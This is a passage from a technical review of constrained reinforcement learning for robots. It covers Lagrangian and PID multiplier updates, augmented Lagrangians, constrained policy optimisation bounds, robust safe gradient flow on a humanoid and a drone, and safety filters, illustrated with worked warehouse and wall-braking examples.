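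Paternain and colleagues avoid this difficulty by describing each policy by its occupation measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Total reward and total cost are then both weighted sums of these frequencies. An earlier result shows that the possible frequencies form a convex set, so for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies, reward and cost are all the same weighted average of theirs. In the junction example, this third policy chooses left or right at random once, then makes the same turn at the next junction.

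A plot of the best reward against the budget therefore never dips below a straight line between any two of its points. In the warehouse example, the best reward is 6 + 4d for budgets d between 0 and 1. The right Lagrange multiplier is the slope of this line, 4, so raising the budget by 0.1 adds 0.4 to the reward. The argument applies only when costs add up over a run, so it does not cover limits on peak cost.

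A neural network can represent only some of the possible policies, so the theorem holds only approximately for it. Let ε be the largest error, at any state, when the network imitates a desired policy's action probabilities. For one constraint, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by

$$(B_r + \lambda B_c)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where B_r and B_c are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. If both bounds are 1, λ is 4, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 5, compared with a largest possible total reward of 100. The bound grows when the robot has to plan further ahead or when the safety limit is expensive to meet.

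A larger network can reduce ε, but only if its output can represent the required distribution over actions. Paternain and colleagues note that the networks in the literature usually output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of such a distribution. A robot that chooses randomly between passing a pallet on the left and passing it on the right needs a distribution with two separate peaks. A single bell curve centred between them would steer the robot towards the pallet.

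The theorem also does not provide a way to find the best policy for each multiplier value. In a simulated grid with a safe bridge and a shorter, unsafe one, Paternain and colleagues required the robot to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when the program computed the exact best path for each multiplier value. When it took a single learning step per value, the gap shrank more slowly. With policies that treated large blocks of the grid as one state, the gap grew, and the coarsest policies failed to learn the task.

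### Damping the multiplier with PID control

Neural policies usually change gradually rather than jumping between routes, but the delay between price and behaviour can still produce oscillation. Let p be the share of trips on the fast route. Ignoring the fact that p must stay between 0 and 1, suppose that training raises p in proportion to the fast route's advantage, 4 − λ, and raises λ in proportion to the excess cost:

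$$\frac{dp}{dt} = a\,(4-\lambda), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = b\,(p-0.3)$$

Here a and b are learning rates. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2} = -ab\,(p-0.3)$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The share of fast trips swings around 30% forever, and the robot is over budget for half of every swing. In many tasks, the curvature of the reward and cost functions makes the swings shrink over time.

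Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow recovery from overshoot in most of the tasks they tried in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move among hazards. They compared the multiplier to an integral controller, which reacts to accumulated error. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost has fallen back to its limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaked. By then the multiplier is too high, so the cost continues to fall.

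Their remedy, published in 2020, is proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, a standard method in engineering:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here Δ is the current cost minus the budget, and I is the running total of Δ, kept at zero or above. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Each K value sets the strength of one term. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method. In the warehouse equations, the proportional term adds damping because the multiplier starts to fall as soon as the cost does. The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the robot exceeds its budget.

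When a four-legged robot with 12 joints had to press buttons among hazards, proportional control removed the oscillations at four cost limits and kept the reward high. A faster integral term also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding a derivative term kept the cost from overshooting. Stooke and colleagues also rescaled the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. After that, multiplying all the rewards by 0.1 or 10 barely changed training.

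Later comparisons were less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. Spoor and colleagues tested both on eight tasks with two cost limits each. By average cost at the end of training, the ordinary method met the limit in 12 of the 16 cases, while PID control and the fixed weights chosen from the earlier sweep each met it in nine. On one navigation task with a limit of 10, PID control had a reward of 22.3 at a cost of 27.5, while the ordinary method had a reward of 6.6 at a cost of 9.1. However, Spoor and colleagues tried only one group of PID settings, with no derivative term. *CSPO* (2026) notes that PID control's extra terms add settings to tune.

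Changing surroundings cause a different kind of oscillation. In a warehouse that gets busier and quieter in a regular cycle, the right value for the multiplier changes too. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies cases in which such a cycle sets off larger oscillations in the multiplier, much as well-timed pushes send a swing higher. PID control removed the extra oscillation, which occurred at a fraction of the cycle's frequency, but the multiplier still rose and fell with the surroundings. PID control recovered only a fifth to a quarter of the ordinary method's loss.

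*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a more elaborate controller that estimates the combined effect of all such disturbances and compensates for it. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this controller. It reduced oscillation in simulation, but the paper leaves tests on real robots to future work.

For a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimises L is zero if the cost is below the budget and the highest allowed value if it is above, so an exact calculation jumps between these extremes even with perfect cost estimates. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) add a quadratic term that makes the multiplier change continuously. They also add a second cost estimate that gives more weight to high-scoring runs, so the multiplier can rise before the average cost reaches the budget.

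On HASARD, a set of simulated tasks with first-person camera images, the method earned more reward than the human baseline in six of 18 settings while keeping the average cost within budget. However, in the bounds for small problems, adjusting the smoothing to reduce the possible constraint violation increases the possible loss of reward. The exact optimum is guaranteed only if engineers set the smoothing from the optimal multiplier, which they would not know in advance.

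### Adding a quadratic penalty

An augmented Lagrangian keeps the multiplier and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, combine this idea with PPO. For one constraint, their objective is

$$J_r - \lambda\,(J_c-d) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[\max(0,\,J_c-d)\big]^2$$

where β sets the strength of the quadratic penalty. The penalty is zero while the robot stays within its budget, and doubling the excess makes it four times as large.

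In the warehouse, this largely prevents the sudden switch between routes. When the multiplier λ is a little below 4, the best share of fast trips is now 0.3 + (4 − λ)/β. With β = 10, the share is 40% at λ = 3 and 31% at λ = 3.9, falling smoothly towards 30% as λ approaches 4. At exactly 4, policies over the budget now score lower, but the always-slow policy still ties with the best one.

With the multiplier, β also doesn't have to be enormous. When λ is fixed at zero, the formula gives 70% fast trips for β = 10 and 34% for β = 100, and the excess disappears only as β goes to infinity. Ding and colleagues state a theorem that a finite β is enough when λ is close to its correct value. A permitted policy that is a stationary point of the new objective then also satisfies the standard conditions for a local optimum of the original problem, though it may not be the best policy overall.

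The multiplier update also includes a term they call momentum, which is proportional to the change in cost since the previous update. Over many updates, these changes add up to a multiple of the current cost, so the term works much like the proportional part of PID control.

The table gives the average reward at the end of training on four simulated tasks. Each task limited how often the robot could exceed certain speeds, positions or torques.

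| Task | Ordinary PPO | PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | PPO-EAL | PPO-EAL with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 596.4 | 597.4 | 597.2 | 597.7 |
| Balance a double pendulum | 577.3 | 575.3 | 576.3 | 577.3 |
| Reach with a robot arm | 18.5 | 18.7 | 35.4 | 33.7 |
| Walk on four legs | 27.2 | 27.1 | 27.5 | 27.6 |

Ordinary PPO broke at least one limit on every task. Ding and colleagues count the Lagrangian version and PPO-EAL with momentum as meeting all the limits, but PPO-EAL without momentum slightly exceeded one on the arm. On three tasks, PPO-EAL's rewards were within 2% of the ordinary Lagrangian version's. The large gain came on the arm, where the unconstrained robot earned about half as much reward as the one trained with PPO-EAL. The limits therefore reduced rewards only a little on these tasks.

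The walking experiment gave less consistent results when repeated with five random seeds, which set the chance events in training. PPO-EAL clearly met all the limits with one seed, came close with one and failed with three. With momentum, it succeeded with two, came close with one and failed with two. The table shows walking results from a seed that succeeded with both versions.

The theory requires β to be large enough, but Ding and colleagues set it to a small value in practice. Making it 50 or 100 times larger caused violations on the walking task, possibly because the penalty then amplified errors in the estimates.

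They also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to fit a gear onto a shaft, using policies trained only in simulation. The constraint allowed contact forces above 15 newtons in at most 0.2% of steps. Over 20 attempts, ordinary PPO succeeded 30% of the time and PPO-EAL 80%. In successful attempts, the average peak force was 53.4 newtons with ordinary PPO, 28.7 with PPO-EAL, and 21.5 with PPO-EAL and momentum. When the shaft was outside the area used in training, PPO-EAL still succeeded in about 80% of 20 attempts, while ordinary PPO never did.

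The constraint made this robot gentler and more adaptable. But even the lowest average peak force was above 15 newtons, because the constraint limits how often the force exceeds the threshold, not by how much. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides only soft limits and its performance on hardware depends heavily on an accurate simulator.

### Giving the multiplier to the policy

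Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the switching part of how the robot operates. In their method, called state augmentation, the policy receives the current multiplier as well as the robot's observations. During training, the policy learns to maximise the penalised reward for each of many sampled multiplier values. The warehouse robot would learn to take the fast route when λ is below 4 and the slow route when it is above.

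The multiplier keeps changing after training, although the neural network does not. The robot starts work with λ = 0, acts for a fixed number of steps, compares its cost with the budget and updates λ with the usual formula. Because λ is a running record of how far the robot has strayed from its budget, it is high after too many close passes, and the robot takes the slow route until its average cost falls back to the budget.

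Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the robot's long-run average cost stays within the limit with probability 1. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest difference between a single cost and the limit. For the warehouse robot, treating each trip as one step, η = 0.5 and B = 0.7 give a maximum shortfall of about 0.12. The proof assumes that some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the limit, that training finds the best policy for every multiplier, and that the measured costs are unbiased estimates of the true averages.

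A smaller η tightens the bound on lost reward but makes the robot slower to react. If the multiplier starts at zero, the warehouse robot begins with 12 fast trips in a row when η = 0.5, and with 115 when η = 0.05. The theorem allows this because a long enough run offsets any bad start. Engineers could instead start the multiplier near 4 if they had an estimate of its right value.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues compared state augmentation with a standard method that keeps training the policy while the multiplier changes. In the patrol example, the standard method's multiplier passed the switching point after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy did not switch until about round 390,000 because it had to relearn the other behaviour. The augmented policy had already learned both behaviours and switched at once. In a larger test, the robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time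 in four different regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs.

The policy also has to work across a suitable range of multipliers. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models whose multiplier changes during use. To set the multiplier's upper bound, the study tested fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 and looked for the largest value up to which the models kept more than 75% of their unpenalised reward. That value was 1 in one simulated environment and 30 in two others. Engineers who use this approach don't need to find one exact multiplier, but they still have to find a workable range for each task.

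Because the multiplier controls only the average safety cost, *Saute RL* instead gives the policy its remaining safety budget for the current run as an input. During training on a task with a simulated car, this method had an average safety cost of 0.22, compared with 16.65 for an ordinary Lagrangian method, and earned a reward of 2.81, compared with 2.91. The worst 1% of runs with the Lagrangian method had a safety cost of at least about 64, while at least 99% of runs with *Saute RL* had none.

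## Can a policy stay within its limits at every training update?

A Lagrange multiplier reacts late, so a robot can run many unsafe policies during training. Some algorithms try to keep every policy within the cost limit throughout training. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) calls this an "anytime" guarantee because engineers can stop training at any point and still have a safe policy. Such guarantees cover only each policy's average cost, and they need a first policy that already meets the limit.

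### How constrained policy optimisation works

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented the first algorithm that aimed to do this for neural network policies of any design. The algorithm, CPO, has to judge a new policy before the robot has tried it, using only data from the current one. It estimates the new policy's cost as

$$J_c(\pi') \approx J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\;a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]$$

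Here π is the current policy, π′ is the new one, and A_c is the cost advantage, an action's extra cost over the current policy's average. The formula evaluates the new policy's actions in the states the current policy visits. If the warehouse robot now takes the slow route on almost every trip, its data contain few moments in the aisle, and the estimate gives little weight to what a new policy would do there.

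The estimate is accurate when the two policies are similar. CPO therefore restricts each update to a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities are close to those of the current policy. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. Each update must keep the average KL divergence over the visited states below a limit δ.

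Solving this problem exactly for a large network takes too much computation, so CPO replaces the reward and the cost with straight-line approximations:

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad v + b^{\top}\Delta \le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta \le \delta$$

Δ is the change in the network's parameters, and v is the current cost minus the budget. The gradients g and b describe how reward and cost respond to each parameter, and the matrix H approximates the KL divergence. An update has four steps:

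1. The robot runs its current policy, and the program estimates v, g, b and H from the data.
2. If some change inside the trust region meets the approximate budget, the program picks the one with the largest predicted gain in reward.
3. If no such change exists, the program takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows.
4. The program checks the proposed change against the estimates from step 1 and shortens it if it fails.

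In a simple example, a policy has only two parameters. Each unit of the first adds 1.5 to the reward and nothing to the cost. Each unit of the second adds 1.25 to the reward and 0.75 to the cost. If H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.01, the trust region allows a step of length up to 0.14. When the cost is exactly at its limit, CPO uses the whole step to raise the first parameter. When the cost is 0.05 over the limit, CPO raises the first parameter by 0.12 and lowers the second by 0.07. When the cost is 0.2 over, no step in the trust region can bring it back within the limit, so CPO lowers the second parameter by the full 0.14, which removes about half of the excess.

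CPO also uses multipliers, but it calculates them from scratch at every update, so they can't lag behind the robot's behaviour as an ordinary Lagrange multiplier does.

### How much the violation bound allows

Achiam and colleagues prove that if the program solves the trust-region problem exactly, before any straight-line approximation, the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

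where ε_c is the new policy's largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, over all states. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_c = 1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the budget by about 1,400. If an unsafe step costs 1, the total discounted cost can never be more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound therefore excludes no policy at all. To limit the excess to 1, engineers would have to shrink δ to about 5 × 10⁻⁹, two million times smaller than a typical setting.

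The worst-case excess is large mainly because of the factor (1 − γ)². A slightly different action leads to a slightly different state, and in the worst case these differences build up over a long run. In practice ε_c is often well below 1, because two similar policies usually have similar costs. A value of 0.01 would reduce the excess to 14. But engineers can't measure ε_c, because it is a maximum over all states, including those the robot has never visited.

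Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that does guarantee the policy stays within the limit. It penalizes any departure from the current policy, but with a discount factor near 1 the penalty is so large that the policy hardly changes. They chose the trust region because it allows larger steps. To make up for its weaker guarantee, they added a margin to the cost, equal to a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. In their tests, the margin removed almost all of the remaining excess over the limit.

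### How CPO compared with other methods

The 2017 tests used simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO held the cost close to its limit, while a Lagrangian method overshot or undershot it. In one task, the Lagrangian method looked safe until about the 350th update, when its four-legged robot learned to run and the cost jumped before the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations for the simplest robot but could greatly reduce its reward.

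In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a harder set of tasks, and found the earlier ranking reversed. Lagrangian methods mostly kept to the cost limit, while CPO exceeded it on nearly every task, which they attributed to errors in CPO's approximations. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests, CPO was again the method that stayed within its limit, so the ranking evidently depends on the tasks and settings.

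Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) left CPO out of their quadruped comparison, *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, because calculations with H take so much computing power. Their results therefore show how less computationally demanding algorithms perform, but not how CPO compares with them. Ding and colleagues make the same objection to CPO, and *ECO* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, adds that it scales poorly to several constraints.

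Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, to walk on flat ground in simulation with joint speeds below 6 radians per second. They tried up to five settings for each method and aimed for no violations. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Method | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with no limit | 25.0 | 533 |
| P3O: penalty that applies only above the limit | 24.1 | 0.96 |
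| P3O with rescaled advantages | 24.1 | 0.49 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 23.7 | 0.99 |
| IPO: penalty that grows steeply near the limit | 24.7 | 1.33 |
| CRPO: works on cost when over the limit, otherwise on reward | 22.3 | 0.96 |
| FOCOPS: finds a better policy first, then fits the network to it | 22.7 | 15.8 |

Several methods removed over 99% of the violations and gave up less than 6% of the reward. They differed more in how much tuning they needed. P3O worked with the first setting when its advantages were rescaled to put reward and cost on a common scale. Plain P3O had 62 violations per episode with the same penalty weight and needed a weight 120 times larger. The Lagrangian method earned a reward below 2 with two of its five settings. Its multiplier could never fall, because the limit was zero and the cost cannot be negative.

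The published version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), covers three robot models and reports that constraints reduced operational errors on real robots. Both versions mainly evaluate the finished policy, so a low figure in the table does not mean a method was safe throughout training.

### Approaching the limit gradually

*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) makes the policy a little safer at each update. Jumping straight to a safe policy may rely on poor estimates, because early in training a robot has little information about which policies are safe. The algorithm first solves a simplified problem in which the policy doesn't have to be a neural network. The solution is guaranteed to lie closer to the set of policies that meet the limits. The algorithm then trains the network to imitate that solution.

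Suppose the warehouse robot takes the fast route on every trip, but its limit is 30% of trips. The targets for the first three updates might be 80%, 65% and 55%. The robot exceeds its limit at each of these updates, but by less each time, and the data it needs for the next step come from a policy much like the one it has just used. Mattick and colleagues prove that methods of this kind converge to the safe set. They report more stable training, especially early on, and results that match or beat carefully tuned competitors. The approach suits training in a simulator, but it does not provide an anytime guarantee for a robot that starts out unsafe.

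*SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) applies a similar idea to tasks that allow no cost at all. CPO's recovery step stops learning the task until the cost is back within its limit, and a robot with a budget of zero may need recovery most of the time. SB-TRPO combines the directions that reduce cost and raise reward, and requires each step to achieve a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction. For example, if the largest possible reduction is 10 and the share is 80%, the update must cut the cost by 8 but can otherwise be chosen to improve the reward.

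The last few violations are the hardest to eliminate. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, point out that a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from. They study a function that estimates which states still allow the robot to avoid breaking the constraint, and prove that its error bound grows as violations become rarer in the data. A robot that has almost stopped failing may therefore misjudge which states are safe and start failing more often again.

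### Robust safe gradient flow

The humanoid and drone in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* learned with a method called robust safe gradient flow. It also solves a small optimisation problem at every update, but it adds a term that CPO's straight-line approximation of the cost lacks. With g, b and v as before, it looks for the direction ξ that solves

$$\min_{\xi}\; \tfrac12\,\lVert \xi - g\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha v + b^{\top}\xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert\xi\rVert^2 \le 0$$

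and then changes the parameters by hξ, where h is the step size. The program wants to move along g, which raises the reward fastest, and settles for the closest direction that meets the condition. The constant α sets how quickly the policy may use up its slack or must remove an excess. The constant β tightens the condition for long steps.

Completing the square shows that the permitted directions form a ball with centre −b/β and radius

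$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert b\rVert^2}{\beta^2} - \frac{2\alpha v}{\beta}}$$

The problem therefore has an exact solution that needs no search. If g lies inside the ball, the program uses it unchanged. Otherwise it takes the nearest point on the surface:

$$\xi = -\frac{b}{\beta} + r\,\frac{g + b/\beta}{\lVert g + b/\beta\rVert}$$

If the cost is so far over budget that the expression under the square root is negative, no direction meets the condition. The program then moves towards lower cost, with ξ = −b/β.

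The table applies these rules to the earlier policy with two parameters, taking α = β = 1.

| Cost minus budget, v | Direction for the harmless parameter | Direction for the costly parameter |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.75 |

When the robot is far below the budget, its updates follow the reward. As it nears the budget, the updates get smaller and shift away from the costly parameter. The harmless parameter also changes more slowly, because the β term penalises any long step. The robot therefore learns more slowly near its limit, even where it could safely learn faster.

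Exactly on budget, CPO held the costly parameter still, while this method lowers it. The difference matters because a real cost function curves. A step that looks neutral on a straight-line approximation can still raise the true cost. If L limits how sharply the cost function curves, the cost after the step satisfies

$$v_{\text{new}} \;\le\; v + h\,b^{\top}\xi + \frac{L h^2}{2}\,\lVert\xi\rVert^2$$

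The condition on ξ guarantees that bᵀξ is at most −αv − (β/2)‖ξ‖². Substituting this gives

$$v_{\text{new}} \;\le\; (1-\alpha h)\,v \;-\; \frac{h}{2}\,(\beta - Lh)\,\lVert\xi\rVert^2$$

If h is smaller than both β/L and 1/α, the last term can only lower the cost. A policy that starts within the budget then stays within it at every update, using at most a fraction αh of its remaining slack per update. A policy that starts over the budget reduces its excess by at least a fraction αh per update, as long as the condition has a solution.

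### How many runs the guarantee needs

This argument assumes that the program knows v and b exactly. A real program estimates them from a limited number of runs, often with shortcuts that make the estimates systematically wrong, an error called bias. Mestres and colleagues account for both in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability no policy during training exceeds its budget by more than

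$$\bar c = \zeta + \epsilon + \frac{(\sqrt{n}\,\tilde\zeta + \epsilon)^2}{2\alpha\,(\beta - Lh)}$$

n is the number of parameters, ε is the allowed sampling error, ζ is the bias in the cost estimate, and ζ̃ is the bias in each component of its gradient. If the first policy is unsafe, the amount by which it exceeds the limit shrinks by the factor 1 − αh per update until only the margin c̄ is left. Engineers who want to meet the original limit can lower the budget by c̄ in advance, provided some policy can keep its cost that far below the limit.

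The theorem also specifies how many independent runs the program must collect before each update. For a large network, the gradient determines the number:

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{2\,n\,B^2\,\ln(4n/p)}{\epsilon^2}$$

B is the largest size of any component in a single run's gradient estimate, and p is the permitted probability that an update's estimates are too inaccurate. Take a network with 100,000 parameters, B = 1 and ε = 0.1. For 99% confidence over 1,000 updates, p must be 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001. Then

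$$N \ge \frac{2 \times 100{,}000 \times \ln(4\times10^{10})}{0.01} \approx 490 \text{ million}$$

With ten-second runs, a single robot would need about 155 years to collect the data for one update.

Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% adds less than 10% to the number of runs, because p appears only inside a logarithm. Halving ε to get a more accurate estimate quadruples the number. Most of the runs are needed because of the size of the network. Estimating the cost alone, if it lies between −1 and 1, would take about 2,600 runs.

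A separate result on reward shows that, under further assumptions, the method repeatedly comes close to policies that satisfy the standard conditions for a local optimum. How close depends on the sampling error and the bias. One of these assumptions is that the update problem always has a solution that satisfies its constraints with some margin.

### Tests on a humanoid and a drone

The method works as an addition to PPO. In the experiments, the program first calculates an ordinary PPO update and keeps it if it meets the condition on ξ. Otherwise, the program replaces the update with the closest permitted direction, and halves the step up to four times if the policy would change too much.

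The humanoid was a Unitree G1, which learned three skills in simulation:

- **Walking:** it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, limit its sideways tilt to 20 degrees and its forward or backward tilt to 29 degrees, and keep its centre of pressure within the area spanned by its feet.
- **Squatting:** its base had to stay at least 0.4 metres high.
- **Crawling:** its base and head had to stay below 0.2 metres, a limit that the researchers tightened from 0.3 metres during training.

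The drone, a Crazyflie, flew to a new target every five seconds while keeping its 10-centimetre clearance. Some obstacles moved at random and others headed towards the drone. To prepare the policies for real hardware, the researchers varied the simulated conditions, including friction for the humanoid, and drag and control delays for the drone.

They trained each policy with five random seeds and measured the share of episodes with at least one violation. Training used 2,048 to 8,192 simulated robots at once. The walking policy took about 520 million steps, or 120 days of simulated walking.

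| Task | Compared with | Result for robust safe gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | PPO | Far fewer violations, similar reward by the end |
| Squatting | PPO | Kept to the height limit, which PPO did not |
| Squatting | CPO | Safer and higher reward |
| Squatting | PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | Safer, very similar reward |
| Squatting | PPO with a well-chosen penalty | About equal in both |
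| Crawling | PPO | Kept to the height limit, which PPO did not |
| Drone flight | PPO with safety penalties | Fewer violations, similar reward |

The policies then ran on the real robots with no further training. The humanoid squatted and crawled, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles while staying inside the arena. These trials were demonstrations, and Mestres and colleagues report no success rates.

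On the squatting task, plain PPO with a well-chosen penalty weight did about as well as the new method, so the new method offers little benefit to engineers who can find that weight. Mestres and colleagues respond with a common objection to fixed penalties, that nobody knows the right weight beforehand. They also found that larger penalties made PPO's training unstable on the drone, but they accept that more careful tuning might have made PPO safer.

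Robust safe gradient flow has no penalty weight, and the researchers report that its own settings needed little tuning on the drone. But one of those settings, α, was 0.1 for the drone and 0.00002 for the humanoid, which is 5,000 times smaller. An engineer with a new robot would still have to choose a value.

The comparison with CPO and the Lagrangian method covers only squatting. It may also favour the new method, robust safe gradient flow, because CPO's trust region limited the KL divergence to 0.01 per update, while the new method had a target of less than 0.08 for its corrected steps. Some of CPO's lower reward could come from slower learning.

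### Which assumptions the experiments break

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet their theorems' requirements for the number of runs or the step size. In the squatting experiment, each update used about 98,000 steps of data, equal to 200 full runs, for a network with more than 160,000 parameters. The theorem would require hundreds of millions of runs.

Their estimates are also biased. The program uses a second neural network to predict costs, takes 20 small PPO steps per update, and leaves out a discount factor that the exact gradient formula includes. The researchers have no tight limits on these biases. In the bound, the gradient bias is multiplied by the square root of the number of parameters, so even a tiny bias per parameter can add up. The theorem also assumes a fixed limit, but the limit for crawling changed during training.

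Even with enough data and no bias, the guarantee would not limit the humanoid's cost. With α = 0.00002, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the last term of c̄ is at least 250, while the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. The guaranteed recovery is also too slow to help. With a step size of 0.5, halving an excess could take about 69,000 updates, and training for squatting lasted only about 6,000.

The figures are more useful with the drone's settings, where the same term is about 0.05 and an excess would halve within about 46 updates. But the drone's safety requirement allows an average of only about 0.005 discounted unsafe steps per run, so a sampling error of 0.1 is still 20 times that limit. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take 10,000 times as many runs.

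Because the theorems guarantee so little, the evidence that these robots stayed within their limits during training comes from the five simulated training runs for each task. This evidence applies only to the conditions the simulator covered.

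## Does correcting unsafe actions limit what a robot can learn?

Guaranteeing a limit on a policy's average cost can require more runs than any robot could make. A safety filter avoids this problem by checking each action individually. When the policy proposes an action, such as a speed, the filter checks whether the robot could still avoid failure after taking it. The filter replaces the action if the robot couldn't, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The policy can even propose actions at random, because the filter enforces the safety limit. But the filter needs a model of how the robot moves, and its corrections change what the robot experiences during training.

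### Three filters at a wall

Suppose a wheeled robot must stop at least 0.5 metres from a wall and can brake at 2 m/s². Its clearance h is its distance from the 0.5-metre line. From speed v the robot needs v²/(2 × 2) = v²/4 metres to stop, so it is safe only if

$$\frac{v^2}{4} \le h, \quad\text{or}\quad v \le 2\sqrt{h}$$

With 0.5 metres of clearance left, the fastest safe speed is 1.41 m/s. At 1.5 m/s the robot is still within its limit but will overshoot it by 6 centimetres even at full braking, so the safe set excludes such states. A filter that looks only one step ahead would miss the danger, because at 50 actions per second the robot covers 3 centimetres in a step and still has 47 left. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) criticises some earlier methods for looking only one step ahead.

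**Control barrier functions.** A barrier function is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast the function can fall. If engineers use the clearance itself as the barrier function, the rule is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h$$

The clearance h shrinks at speed v, so the rule requires v ≤ kh, and the robot must slow down as it approaches the line. With k = 1 per second, the rule allows 0.5 m/s at a clearance of 0.5 metres, about a third of the safe speed. With k = 4 per second, it allows 2 m/s at the same clearance, and the robot then needs a metre to stop, which takes it to the wall.

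No single k works at every distance. With k = 1, the rule limits speed more than necessary near the wall, but at 9 metres it allows 9 m/s, from which the robot needs 20 metres to stop. The clearance is a poor barrier function for this robot because it doesn't account for braking distance. A better one is h − v²/4, the clearance that would remain after full braking.

When an action has several components, the filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Suppose a robot can set its velocity directly, and the proposed action is to move at 1 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it. With k = 1 and 0.5 metres of clearance, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.5 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

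**Reachability analysis.** This method calculates the largest possible safe set before the robot starts work. Let g(s) be the safety margin in state s, here the clearance. The program looks for a function V that satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\big\{g(s),\; \max_a V(s')\big\}$$

where s′ is the state that follows action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it does its best to stay safe from now on. At the wall it equals h − v²/4, so the filter allows exactly 1.41 m/s. It can leave the policy alone until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set and then apply full braking.

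Calculating V exactly requires covering every combination of values the state variables can take. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports that this method does not scale beyond six continuous variables. A neural network can approximate V for larger problems, but its errors remove the guarantee.

**Predictive filters** plan ahead while the robot is moving. At each step, the program searches for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the proposed action and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. The robot carries out only the first action, and then the program plans again. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' version tracks all the states that could result from bounded disturbances and requires every one to stay within the limits. Predictive filters usually need less preparation than the other two but more computation during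 operation.

The robot needs 0.71 seconds to stop from 1.41 m/s. If the program plans only 0.4 seconds ahead, it can find a complete stop only from 0.8 m/s or less, so it forbids higher speeds that are safe.

| Filter | Fastest speed allowed at 0.5 m clearance | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier on clearance, k = 1 | 0.5 m/s | 0.06 m |
| Barrier on clearance, k = 4 | 2 m/s | 1 m |
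| Reachability | 1.41 m/s | 0.5 m |
| Predictive, 0.4 seconds ahead | 0.8 m/s | 0.16 m |
| Predictive, 1 second ahead | 1.41 m/s | 0.5 m |

Some filters save computation by checking a single backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, instead of searching for a plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares how permissive three of these filters are, based on the set of states in which each does not change the policy's actions. Permissiveness matters most for fast robots. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) tests its filter on car racing because a car at its physical limits has little room for excess caution.

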